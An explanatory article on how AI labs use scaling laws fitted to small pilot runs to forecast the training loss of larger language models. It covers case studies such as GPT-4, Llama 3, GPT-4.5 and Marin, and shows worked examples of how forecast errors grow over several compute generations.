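# How Many Model Generations Ahead an AI Lab's Scaling Experiments Can Forecast

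## Model generations, training loss and scaling laws

Before an AI company trains a very large language model, it usually trains a series of much smaller ones to predict how the large one will turn out. These predictions, called scaling forecasts, rely on fitted formulas called scaling laws. They matter commercially because a single large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some have been accurate, including OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's training result from far smaller runs. Whether the method also works two or three generations ahead depends on what the forecaster is predicting and how far apart the generations are.

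### From a probability to a loss

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them in stages, the first and usually longest of which is pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of these predictions, the developer has a base model.

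Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into a usable product. Its most important part today is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

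Loss is the score for the first stage. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after reading "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.10 after "I really like" (these probabilities are invented). The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss on the sentence is their average, 2.30. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.20 would lower the average to 2.07. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

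This average is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the two rise and fall together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent. The equivalence comes from information theory. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text better could also compress it into a smaller file.

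A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. Developers use held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorising. OpenAI, for example, scored 13 of its base models on one fixed set drawn from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). GPT-4's loss on that set was about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% on the correct next token (杨, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, 2026). Anthropic's first Claude model scored 0.313 on Anthropic's own measure (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The two companies measure on different data, so the lower figure does not show that the first Claude predicted text better than GPT-4.

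Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a similar problem. Suppose a model's losses over a passage add up to 100. The average is 2.0 if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 50 tokens and 2.5 if it cuts it into 40 longer ones, even though the model predicts the text equally well. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this as one of two obvious weaknesses of loss as a measure. The other is that loss covers only pretraining. Forecasters can tolerate the tokenizer problem because they compare a company's models with one another on one test set, but the second weakness is harder to avoid.

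### The scaling law

The input to the forecast is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard model that uses every parameter on every token, a common estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold increases compute a hundredfold.

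When researchers train models of several sizes and plot the results, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve that this formula fits well:

L(C) = c + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. The other three symbols are constants that the forecaster estimates from pilot runs, which are small training runs made at several sizes for this purpose.

The floor, c, is the loss that the curve approaches but never passes, however much compute the developer adds. A floor exists partly because text is not fully predictable. Many words could reasonably follow "I really like", and no amount of training reveals which one a particular writer chose. Nobody knows the true floor for a body of text, as Pachocki concedes in 杨's summary, so the c in a forecast is an estimate that comes from the fit.

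The amplitude, A, scales the curve's height above the floor. If the forecaster measures compute in units of a reference run, A is the height of that run's loss above the floor. A training method with half the amplitude but the same floor and exponent would have a loss half as far above the floor at every scale.

The exponent, α, sets how fast that distance shrinks. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, call the distance the excess loss and give two rules for it. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−α), and halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. Halving therefore takes 32 times the compute when α is 0.2 and 1,024 times when α is 0.1.

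In an invented example, the floor is 1.5, the exponent is 0.1 and the reference run's loss is 2.5, so A is 1. Each row below has a hundred times the compute of the row above it.

| Compute, relative to the reference run | Excess loss | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 100 | 0.631 | 2.131 | 0.369 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 1.898 | 0.233 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 1.751 | 0.147 |

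The loss improves by less each time, and a plot of the third column would look like progress running out. But the excess shrinks by the same 37% at every step, and this regularity is what makes the formula useful for forecasting. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides:

log(L − c) = log A − α·log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. The excess losses in the table fall on that line when plotted on axes where each tick marks a factor of ten. Every hundredfold step moves two ticks to the right and a fifth of a tick down. A forecaster whose pilot runs fall on the line can extend it to predict the excess loss of a model that has not been trained yet.

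Straight-line extrapolation only works if the estimated floor is about right, because the forecaster has to subtract the floor from the loss first. Suppose a developer wants to lower the loss from 1.9 to 1.8, and the exponent is 0.1. If the floor is 1.5, the excess loss above it has to fall by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, which takes about 18 times the compute. If the floor is 1.7, the excess has to halve, which takes 1,024 times the compute.

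The line also applies only to some models. Zhao and Ren describe the straight stretch as the middle of a longer curve, which starts with a plateau, where models have too little data to learn much, and ends at the floor. They write that an exponent describes the measured family of models over the fitted range, and that new data or a new training method can shift both the slope and the floor. The forecaster therefore keeps the data mix, architecture, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), tokenizer and training schedule the same across the pilot runs, and the forecast applies only to that recipe.

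### What counts as a generation

People in the field use "generation" in at least three ways. It can mean a new product name, as in GPT-4 and GPT-5. It can also mean the approximate time between a company's major models, or a step up in training compute. Among OpenAI's early models, each whole-number GPT used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, so a new name also meant a new compute step. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern.

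Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the numbers. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, most language models used around a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Researchers then found ways to use far more compute productively in post-training. These techniques are behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, instead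 of $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the test.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Post-training at that scale would have needed many more experiments on a large, slow model, as well as training data that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI instead pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and called the result GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at a model of that name. Anyone who assumed in 2023 that GPT-5 would be a hundred times the scale of GPT-4 would have forecast a different model from the one OpenAI released, even with a good scaling law.

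The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Model names have continued to track training loss only loosely. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses on the record OpenAI published in November 2026. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. By 机器之心's figures, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a pretraining loss of 0.250 and Fable 5.1 in August with a loss of 0.248.

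Time is also a poor substitute for compute. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the models using the most compute grew about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. But it also found that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At that slower pace, a hundredfold increase would take more than a decade.

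Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes that this figure includes the RL stage. Vladimir Nesov comments there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. But 机器之心 reports that the models below 10²⁶ FLOP include some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have contributed more to recent gains than the size of training runs.

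From here on, a generation means a hundredfold increase (two orders of magnitude) in pretraining compute, unless another sense is stated. One drawback of this definition is that a company can improve its products a great deal in a year without completing a generation, as Anthropic seems to have done. The advantage is that we can calculate with the distance of a forecast, because the scaling law is written in terms of compute, C, rather than product names or months.

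### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who says that a company can "predict its next model" may mean any of three things.

The narrowest claim is that the company can predict the model's loss. The scaling law gives this prediction directly from the planned compute, and the company can check it when pretraining ends. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

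Scaling laws don't directly predict what a model will be able to do, which matters more to customers and governments than its loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902. But according to 机器之心, it scores 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Much of the difference comes from the RL stage, which doesn't affect pretraining loss. Abilities are hard to predict from loss even for base models. When OpenAI's loss record came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

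The most ambitious claim is about when a later model will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and the forecast date depends on which one is used. Forecasters often prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because it depends on how people use AI, transformative AI could arrive years after AGI if firms are slow to reorganise. To estimate when either will arrive, a forecaster needs a predicted loss for models that may be several generations off, some idea of which abilities come with that loss and how much post-training adds, and a forecast of how quickly the company will get the compute. Pilot runs supply only the predicted loss, so the rest has to come from other evidence.

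## Forecasting the next training run from small runs

AI companies rarely publish the pilot runs behind their forecasts, so the procedure is easiest to follow in the work of Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena that develops language models in public. In 2026 Marin released Delphi, a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, along with a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. Marin's *About Delphi* describes the recipe, the sizes and the result.

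### Freezing the recipe

The forecaster first fixes the training recipe. All of Delphi's models, for example, train on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and use the same learning-rate schedule, with warmup over the first tenth of training and decay over the last fifth.

Differences in training data can spoil a comparison of loss curves without anyone noticing. Marin trained two larger models after Delphi, and their loss curves are not directly comparable because one was trained on more code, which is easier to predict than prose.

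The harder choice is which recipe to freeze. The newest one probably gives a better model for the money, but nobody has yet seen how it behaves at scale. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes making this choice for Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. The two earlier models had finished within 1% of their loss targets, with no sudden jumps in loss. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design, so Dial required a bigger advantage from such a design. Choosing a predictable run can therefore mean giving up some performance.

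### Choosing the sizes

A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this division of compute as the core of the subject. A pilot run that divides its compute badly has a higher loss than it could have reached with the same compute. If the small pilots divide it well and the larger ones don't, the slope fitted for the forecast will be wrong.

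The thorough solution is an IsoFLOP grid, which Delphi uses. At each compute budget, the team trains several models of different sizes, using fewer tokens for the larger ones to keep compute constant. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, and the team fits the scaling law to the lowest points of these curves. A solution that takes much less compute is to fix the ratio of tokens to parameters and train one model per budget, but the resulting forecast holds only for that ratio. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) reports that, at a fixed ratio, a law with only two constants describes benchmark accuracy for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

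Small pilots save compute. Ten pilots that each use a thousandth of the final run's compute add 1% to the total, while ten at a tenth double it. But larger pilots make forecasts more reliable, because a longer extrapolation magnifies any error in the fit. They can also reveal the value of methods that are worthwhile only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, save a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A team whose pilots were all near 10²⁰ would see almost none of that benefit and might drop the method.

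### Carrying the learning rate from small models to large ones

Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer picks and the model does not learn. The most sensitive is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. A rate that is too high makes the loss jump or training collapse, and one that is too low wastes compute.

A team can try a dozen learning rates on small models and keep the best, but it cannot do that with a run that costs a hundred million dollars. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason for the company's work on predictable scaling. The forecast also depends on a good learning rate for the large run, because a large model with a poor one will end with a higher loss than the curve from well-tuned small models predicts.

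The best learning rate changes with a neural network's size because the same rate has a larger effect in a wider network, meaning one with more units in each layer. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Under Adam, a common optimiser, one update moves every weight by about the learning rate, say 0.001. If the signals are about 1 in size and all the weights move in a direction that raises the unit's output, the output rises by about 1 in a network 1,000 units wide and by about 10 in a network 10,000 units wide.

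Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a remedy called maximal update parametrisation, or muP. Under muP, the developer lowers the learning rate of the hidden layers in proportion to width, to 0.0001 in the example, and makes matching adjustments to the starting weights and the output layer. One update then changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so the best setting for a narrow model is close to the best for a wide one. In 2022 they tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The larger model beat OpenAI's published results for that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run.

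Runs differ in length as well as width, and a longer run needs a lower learning rate. Delphi therefore combines a rule descended from muP with a correction of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, which trained on 628 billion tokens, the correction cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its uncorrected value.

For the 535B model, Dial's team instead measured good learning rates on small models and fitted a formula to them. The formula multiplies the rate by 0.45 when the number of tokens grows tenfold and by 0.79 when the width doubles. This approach picks up effects that the theory leaves out, but it needs more runs, and the forecast then rests on two extrapolations, one for the learning rate and one for the loss.

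### Fitting, testing and writing the forecast down

Once the pilots finish, the forecaster estimates the floor, amplitude and exponent from their losses. A law in compute alone needs only these three constants but assumes that every pilot divided its compute well between parameters and tokens. Other laws treat parameters and tokens separately, so they can also use badly divided pilots. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) uses model size, batch size (how much text the model reads per update) and the number of updates. Its model beat the standard two-variable law at extrapolating up to a thousandfold in compute.

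Forecasters can also include losses from partway through each run in the fit. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that this greatly improves the fit, although it has little theoretical justification because a half-finished long run does not have the same loss as a finished short one.

Before trusting the curve, the forecaster should use it to predict a pilot run left out of the fit. Delphi's fit stopped at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the team held back runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³, roughly 3, 30 and 300 times as much compute. It trained several copies of these with different random seeds. The spread between copies shows how much the result varies by chance, so the forecaster can learn nothing from a miss smaller than that spread.

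The next step is to write down the forecast before the result is known. A forecaster has to decide whether to drop a noisy pilot, how small the pilots can be and which formula to use, and each decision shifts the prediction slightly. Someone who already knows the result can make these decisions so that the prediction matches it. Marin therefore posts its predictions on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, before a run starts.

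Delphi's forecast for its 10²³ FLOP model came within 0.2% of the final loss. Errors expressed this way look small because most of the loss is a floor that more compute can't lower. On the invented curve from the previous section, whose floor is 1.5, using 300 times the compute lowers the loss from 2.5 to about 2.07. A model that finished 1% above that would only match one trained with 30% less compute. A 0.2% error is equivalent to about 7% less compute, which is still a very good result for a 300-fold extrapolation.

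### GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on held-out text from the company's codebase. OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, the same law as before with b in place of −α, to the losses on that text of models that used the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started and used no partial results from that run. In OpenAI's published plot, GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve, but the company did not publish a figure for the error or the fitted constants.

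The forecast spanned two generations of compute, a factor of ten thousand. But OpenAI had already settled GPT-4's recipe and begun training the model when it made the forecast.

The second forecast concerned programming. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI used pilots with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and this formula:

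−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

The left side is the negative of the average log pass rate over a set of problems P. It is zero when the model always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. The right side is a power law without a floor, where α and k are positive constants (this α is an amplitude, unlike the exponent α above). Suppose k is 0.1 and the small model's typical pass rate is 25%. Using 1,000 times the compute halves the left side, which is the same as taking the square root of the typical pass rate, so the forecast pass rate is 50%.

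A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and very low rates take a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model could solve at least once, given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well the smaller models did on them. It published the plot for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket.

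Because the hardest problems were left out, the method's success shows only that it can predict how much more reliably a large model will solve problems that small models sometimes solve. It can't forecast performance on problems that the small models never solve, which are the ones people most want to know about.

OpenAI also reported a case where extrapolation would have given the wrong answer. Hindsight Neglect comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks the model to judge whether taking a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster with results from only the small models would have predicted a poor score.

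### Llama 3

For its Llama 3 models, described in a 2024 paper, Meta also forecast benchmark accuracy before the large run began. The pilot models had between 40 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The target model had 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta first related training compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers on a benchmark, which changes smoothly with scale. It then related that probability to accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy. Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, though the finished model used about 3,800 times the compute of the largest pilot, or 3.6 orders.

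The second stage was easier because Meta's curve from probability to accuracy included older models that had used more compute than the pilots, so part of the curve was already known at higher scores. A company forecasting well beyond anything it has built would not have those data points.

Meta also used the same pilot runs to choose its model's size. The scaling law it fitted to them put the optimal size for its compute budget at 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. An error in the law would have given Meta a model of the wrong size as well as a wrong prediction.

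### GPT-4.5

Engineers still have much work to do after a training run has been forecast. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the run did not fit into one computing cluster, so OpenAI had to spread it over several. The team also made a number of very large test runs to find problems before the real one started.

Some problems survived testing. ZenML, a software company that summarised OpenAI's public discussion of the project, describes a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, the programming library that OpenAI used. The bug caused crashes as rarely as once in a thousand steps, which is easy to dismiss in a short test. Other faults initially slowed the run so much that it was expected to take about two years. Fixing them brought the estimate down to a workable length.

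Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, interviewed Chen just before the release of GPT-4.5. Chen said OpenAI projects a model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude". When Kantrowitz asked whether returns were tailing off, Chen said they were the same as before.

An order of magnitude is half a generation, but Chen used the term a little loosely, for gains in compute "and in efficiency improvements". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) also credits changes in architecture and optimisation, so the model differed from GPT-4 in more than compute. OpenAI published neither the projection nor the error, so outsiders have only Chen's word that the model matched the projection.

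GPT-4.5 underwhelmed users. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, which most customers already had. It also scored far below o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on several tests in OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
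| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table. Its best result against o3-mini was on factual questions, where one would expect more pretraining to help. Human testers preferred it to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons. That is a real advantage, but not many people would pay fifteen times as much for it.

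tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, blames much of the disappointment on timing. GPT-4 had arrived after GPT-3.5 with little in between. By the time GPT-4.5 appeared, OpenAI had spent two years releasing improved versions of GPT-4 and then reasoning models, so customers compared it with those and hardly noticed what the extra pretraining had added.

To isolate the effect of compute, tmychow fitted benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5, at an assumed ten times GPT-4's compute, scored on or above the trend. This is decent evidence that the scaling trend had not broken, but it depends on estimates of OpenAI's compute and on models from a different company, whose post-training also differs.

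The claim that GPT-4.5 followed the scaling law is compatible with the complaint that it was disappointing. On OpenAI's loss record, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token rose only from about 40% for GPT-4 to 42% for GPT-4.5. A forecaster could predict that improvement perfectly without knowing whether customers would want GPT-4.5 at its price, or that reasoning models would overtake it on mathematics first.

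### Forecasts on the public record in 2025 and 2026

Marin has since repeated the exercise at larger sizes. Before training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP, it registered a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished model's loss was slightly lower, within 1% of the prediction. A 67-billion-parameter model also came within 1% of its predicted loss.

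The 535B model is a bigger test, with about twenty times the compute of Marin's previous largest run. It uses 23 billion parameters on each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team forecast its score on Paloma, a standard collection of held-out text, from runs 300 times smaller. In September, a few weeks into the run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was going "almost boringly well" and was in line with the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November.

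Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) presents this forecast as only a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. It did so by updating the data mix and lengthening the passages the model reads. If such a model beats its forecast, the final score alone can't show whether the law was too pessimistic or the improvements worked. A score below the forecast would be much more informative, because the changes were meant to raise it.

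### Signs of a failing forecast

The earliest warning of a bad forecast comes from the residuals, the gaps between each small run's measured loss and the fitted curve. Random scatter is harmless. But if the smallest and largest runs both lie above the curve and the middle ones lie below it, the formula has the wrong shape, and its error will grow beyond the largest run. The cause may be a poor estimate of the loss floor, or a learning rate that drifts away from its best value as models grow.

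Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports losses that allow a rough check of forecasts from small runs. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, trained models with one recipe at four scales and measured loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. On a private set of code, the losses at roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. If the runs were exactly tenfold apart, a power law with a floor, fitted to the first three losses, predicts about 0.185 for the fourth. Magic's text suggests that the third run was nearer 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would raise the prediction to about 0.190. The actual loss was still higher. The gap could be noise, since a curve with three constants fits any three such points exactly, including their errors, but a forecaster would want to understand it before extending the curve to 10²⁵ FLOP.

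Once the large run is under way, the team checks whether its loss follows the expected path. The scaling law doesn't predict this path because it only relates finished runs to one another. The path depends heavily on the schedule, and the loss usually drops faster near the end as the learning rate falls, so teams need a separate prediction for the middle of the run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that one can usually estimate the final loss from about a third of the way through, when stopping the run would still save most of the money.

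In 2025, short trials failed to predict an instability in the training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. Marin had largely scaled up the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model. The trials, at 22 billion and 70 billion parameters, had run smoothly, with losses ahead of schedule according to Marin's log. But between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, the loss in the real run became unstable and began to spike. The team eventually added QK norm, which keeps the numbers inside the model's attention mechanism from growing too large, and continued training from the existing model. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. The team still had to repeat the final phase after it found contaminated data and a fault in the shuffling of the text.

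The problem had not appeared in trials at the right size, probably because they were too short to reach it. Before the 535B run, Dial's team deliberately looked for such faults, in one check by raising the learning rate slightly. At the planned rate, the largest spike in the embedding layer's gradient (the signal that drives the updates) was about 6 times the median. Raising the rate by 20% increased the spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The pilots had looked fine even though they were close to becoming unstable, and the team changed how it trained that layer.

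A restart is weaker evidence against a forecast than it looks. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI routinely stops, diagnoses and restarts its large runs, and did so with GPT-4, whose loss forecast was accurate. OpenAI's engineers have also said that about half of the alarming signs during a run turn out to be false alarms. A spike in the loss usually comes from a bug or an unstable setting, and a run can recover from either. A smooth run whose loss stays above its predicted path is more worrying, because there may be no fault to fix and the scaling law itself may be wrong at that size.

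## How the error of a fitted scaling law grows with distance

When a large run finishes with a higher loss than predicted, the company has to judge whether the miss is ordinary or its scaling law has broken down. To do that, it needs to estimate the ordinary error and how much it grows for a model two or three generations away. The standard statistical formula for the error of an extended straight line covers only random scatter in the pilot runs, and the error it gives stays small even at great distances. Errors from mistaking the shape of the curve, especially its floor, grow much faster, and a forecaster usually can't detect these mistakes from the pilot runs.

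### The error of an extended straight line

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute and y the base-10 logarithm of the excess loss. If the forecaster knows the floor, the scaling law is a straight line in x and y. Individual runs land slightly above or below it because they start from different random weights and read their data in different orders. The scatter, s, is the typical size of these deviations.

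The forecaster fits the line by least squares, which means choosing the height and slope that make the total of the squared deviations as small as possible. Such a line always passes through the centre of the data, where x and y take their average values, x̄ and ȳ. The forecast for a model at x* is therefore

ŷ = ȳ + b·(x* − x̄)

where b is the fitted slope. Errors enter through ȳ and through b. The average of n pilots, each with scatter s, has a standard error of s/√n. The slope has a standard error of s/√Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the pilots from x̄, so widely spaced pilots give a more precise slope. The slope error counts in proportion to the distance x* − x̄, since tilting a line moves its far end more than its middle. The errors in height and slope are independent, so their squares add up:

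standard error = s·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Suppose a company measures compute relative to its next planned model, so that model is at x = 0. It trains six pilots at x = −4.5, −4, −3.5, −3, −2.5 and −2. The largest uses a hundredth of the planned compute, and all six use about 1.5% in total. Their mean x is −3.25 and Sxx is 4.375. Let s be 0.005, so a run's excess loss typically lands about 1.2% from the line.

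| Generations beyond the largest pilot | x* | Standard error of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.2% |

The standard error grows steadily, by about 1.1 percentage points per generation, and reaches 5% in the last row, a hundred-million-fold extrapolation. With only six pilots, a 95% range extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, so even that range is roughly ±14% of an excess loss that is itself small by then.

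The formula can also help plan pilots. Running each pilot twice would cut the error for the next model from 1.9% to 1.3%. Running three pilots at each end of the range and none in between would cut the error by the same amount for about the same compute, but the team could not then check whether the points lie on a straight line.

Averaging over many runs reduces random scatter but not the error from bad tuning, because a poorly chosen learning rate can only raise the loss. This matters most for the smallest pilots. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, sampled hyperparameter settings at random for models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. The team could not fit a usable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per size, and needed 256 for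 an accurate one.

If a small pilot's loss is too high, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast for a large model is too optimistic. In the worked example, if the smallest pilot's excess loss is 2% too high, the forecast is 1.5% too low for the next model and about 5% too low four generations out, which is as large as the whole standard error in the table.

### When the floor is wrong

The standard errors above take the floor as known. Suppose instead that the forecaster has it wrong, and that the true law is

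L = 0.6 + 0.4·C^(−0.1)

with compute again measured relative to the next model, so that model's loss will be 1.0. The pilots this time have no scatter. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the floor is 0.4 draws a curve through the smallest and largest pilots. To pass through both, the curve needs an exponent of about 0.081 and an amplitude of 0.575. Over the whole range of the pilots, this curve differs from the true one by at most about 0.5%. Beyond the pilots, the two separate.

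| Generations beyond the largest pilot | True loss | Forecast with a floor of 0.4 | Gap | Compute needed to reach the forecast loss, relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 2.5% | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.796 | 6.6% | 12 times |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.673 | 11% | about 2,300 times |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.588 | 16% | impossible |

The last forecast is below the true floor of 0.6, so no amount of compute could achieve the predicted loss. The forecast error also grows as the improvement from each generation shrinks. The second generation lowers the true loss by 0.148 from the first, and its forecast is off by 0.056. The fourth lowers the true loss by only 0.059 from the third, and its forecast is off by 0.112, almost twice the improvement.

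Scatter causes much less error than the wrong floor. On this curve, the 5.2% standard error at four generations applies to an excess of 0.1, so it amounts to about 0.005. The error from the wrong floor is about twenty times as large. Far from the pilots, the floor makes up most of the loss, so a mistake about the floor shifts the forecast by almost the same amount.

A floor that is too high causes the opposite error. With a floor of 0.8, the same method forecasts a loss 3.6% too high for the next model and 9% too high for the one after. A company relying on these forecasts could cancel a worthwhile run.

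### Why pilots rarely reveal the floor

A lower floor leaves more excess loss at every pilot, but within the range of the pilots a smaller exponent nearly cancels the difference, leaving only a slight bend. In the example, the middle pilots are below the wrong curve by up to 0.007, while the scatter assumed earlier moves a single run by 0.007 to 0.013. By a rough calculation, the company would need to repeat its whole set of pilots 15 to 20 times to detect the bend reliably, which would use about a quarter of the compute of the run it wants to forecast.

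Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on real pilots. The usual way to fit a scaling law is to start a search from many initial guesses and keep the curve that fits best. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other curves that fit at least as well as that one, then compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic at 300 times the compute of the largest run. On four published sets of runs, the two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, and a factor of 146 is more than a whole generation.

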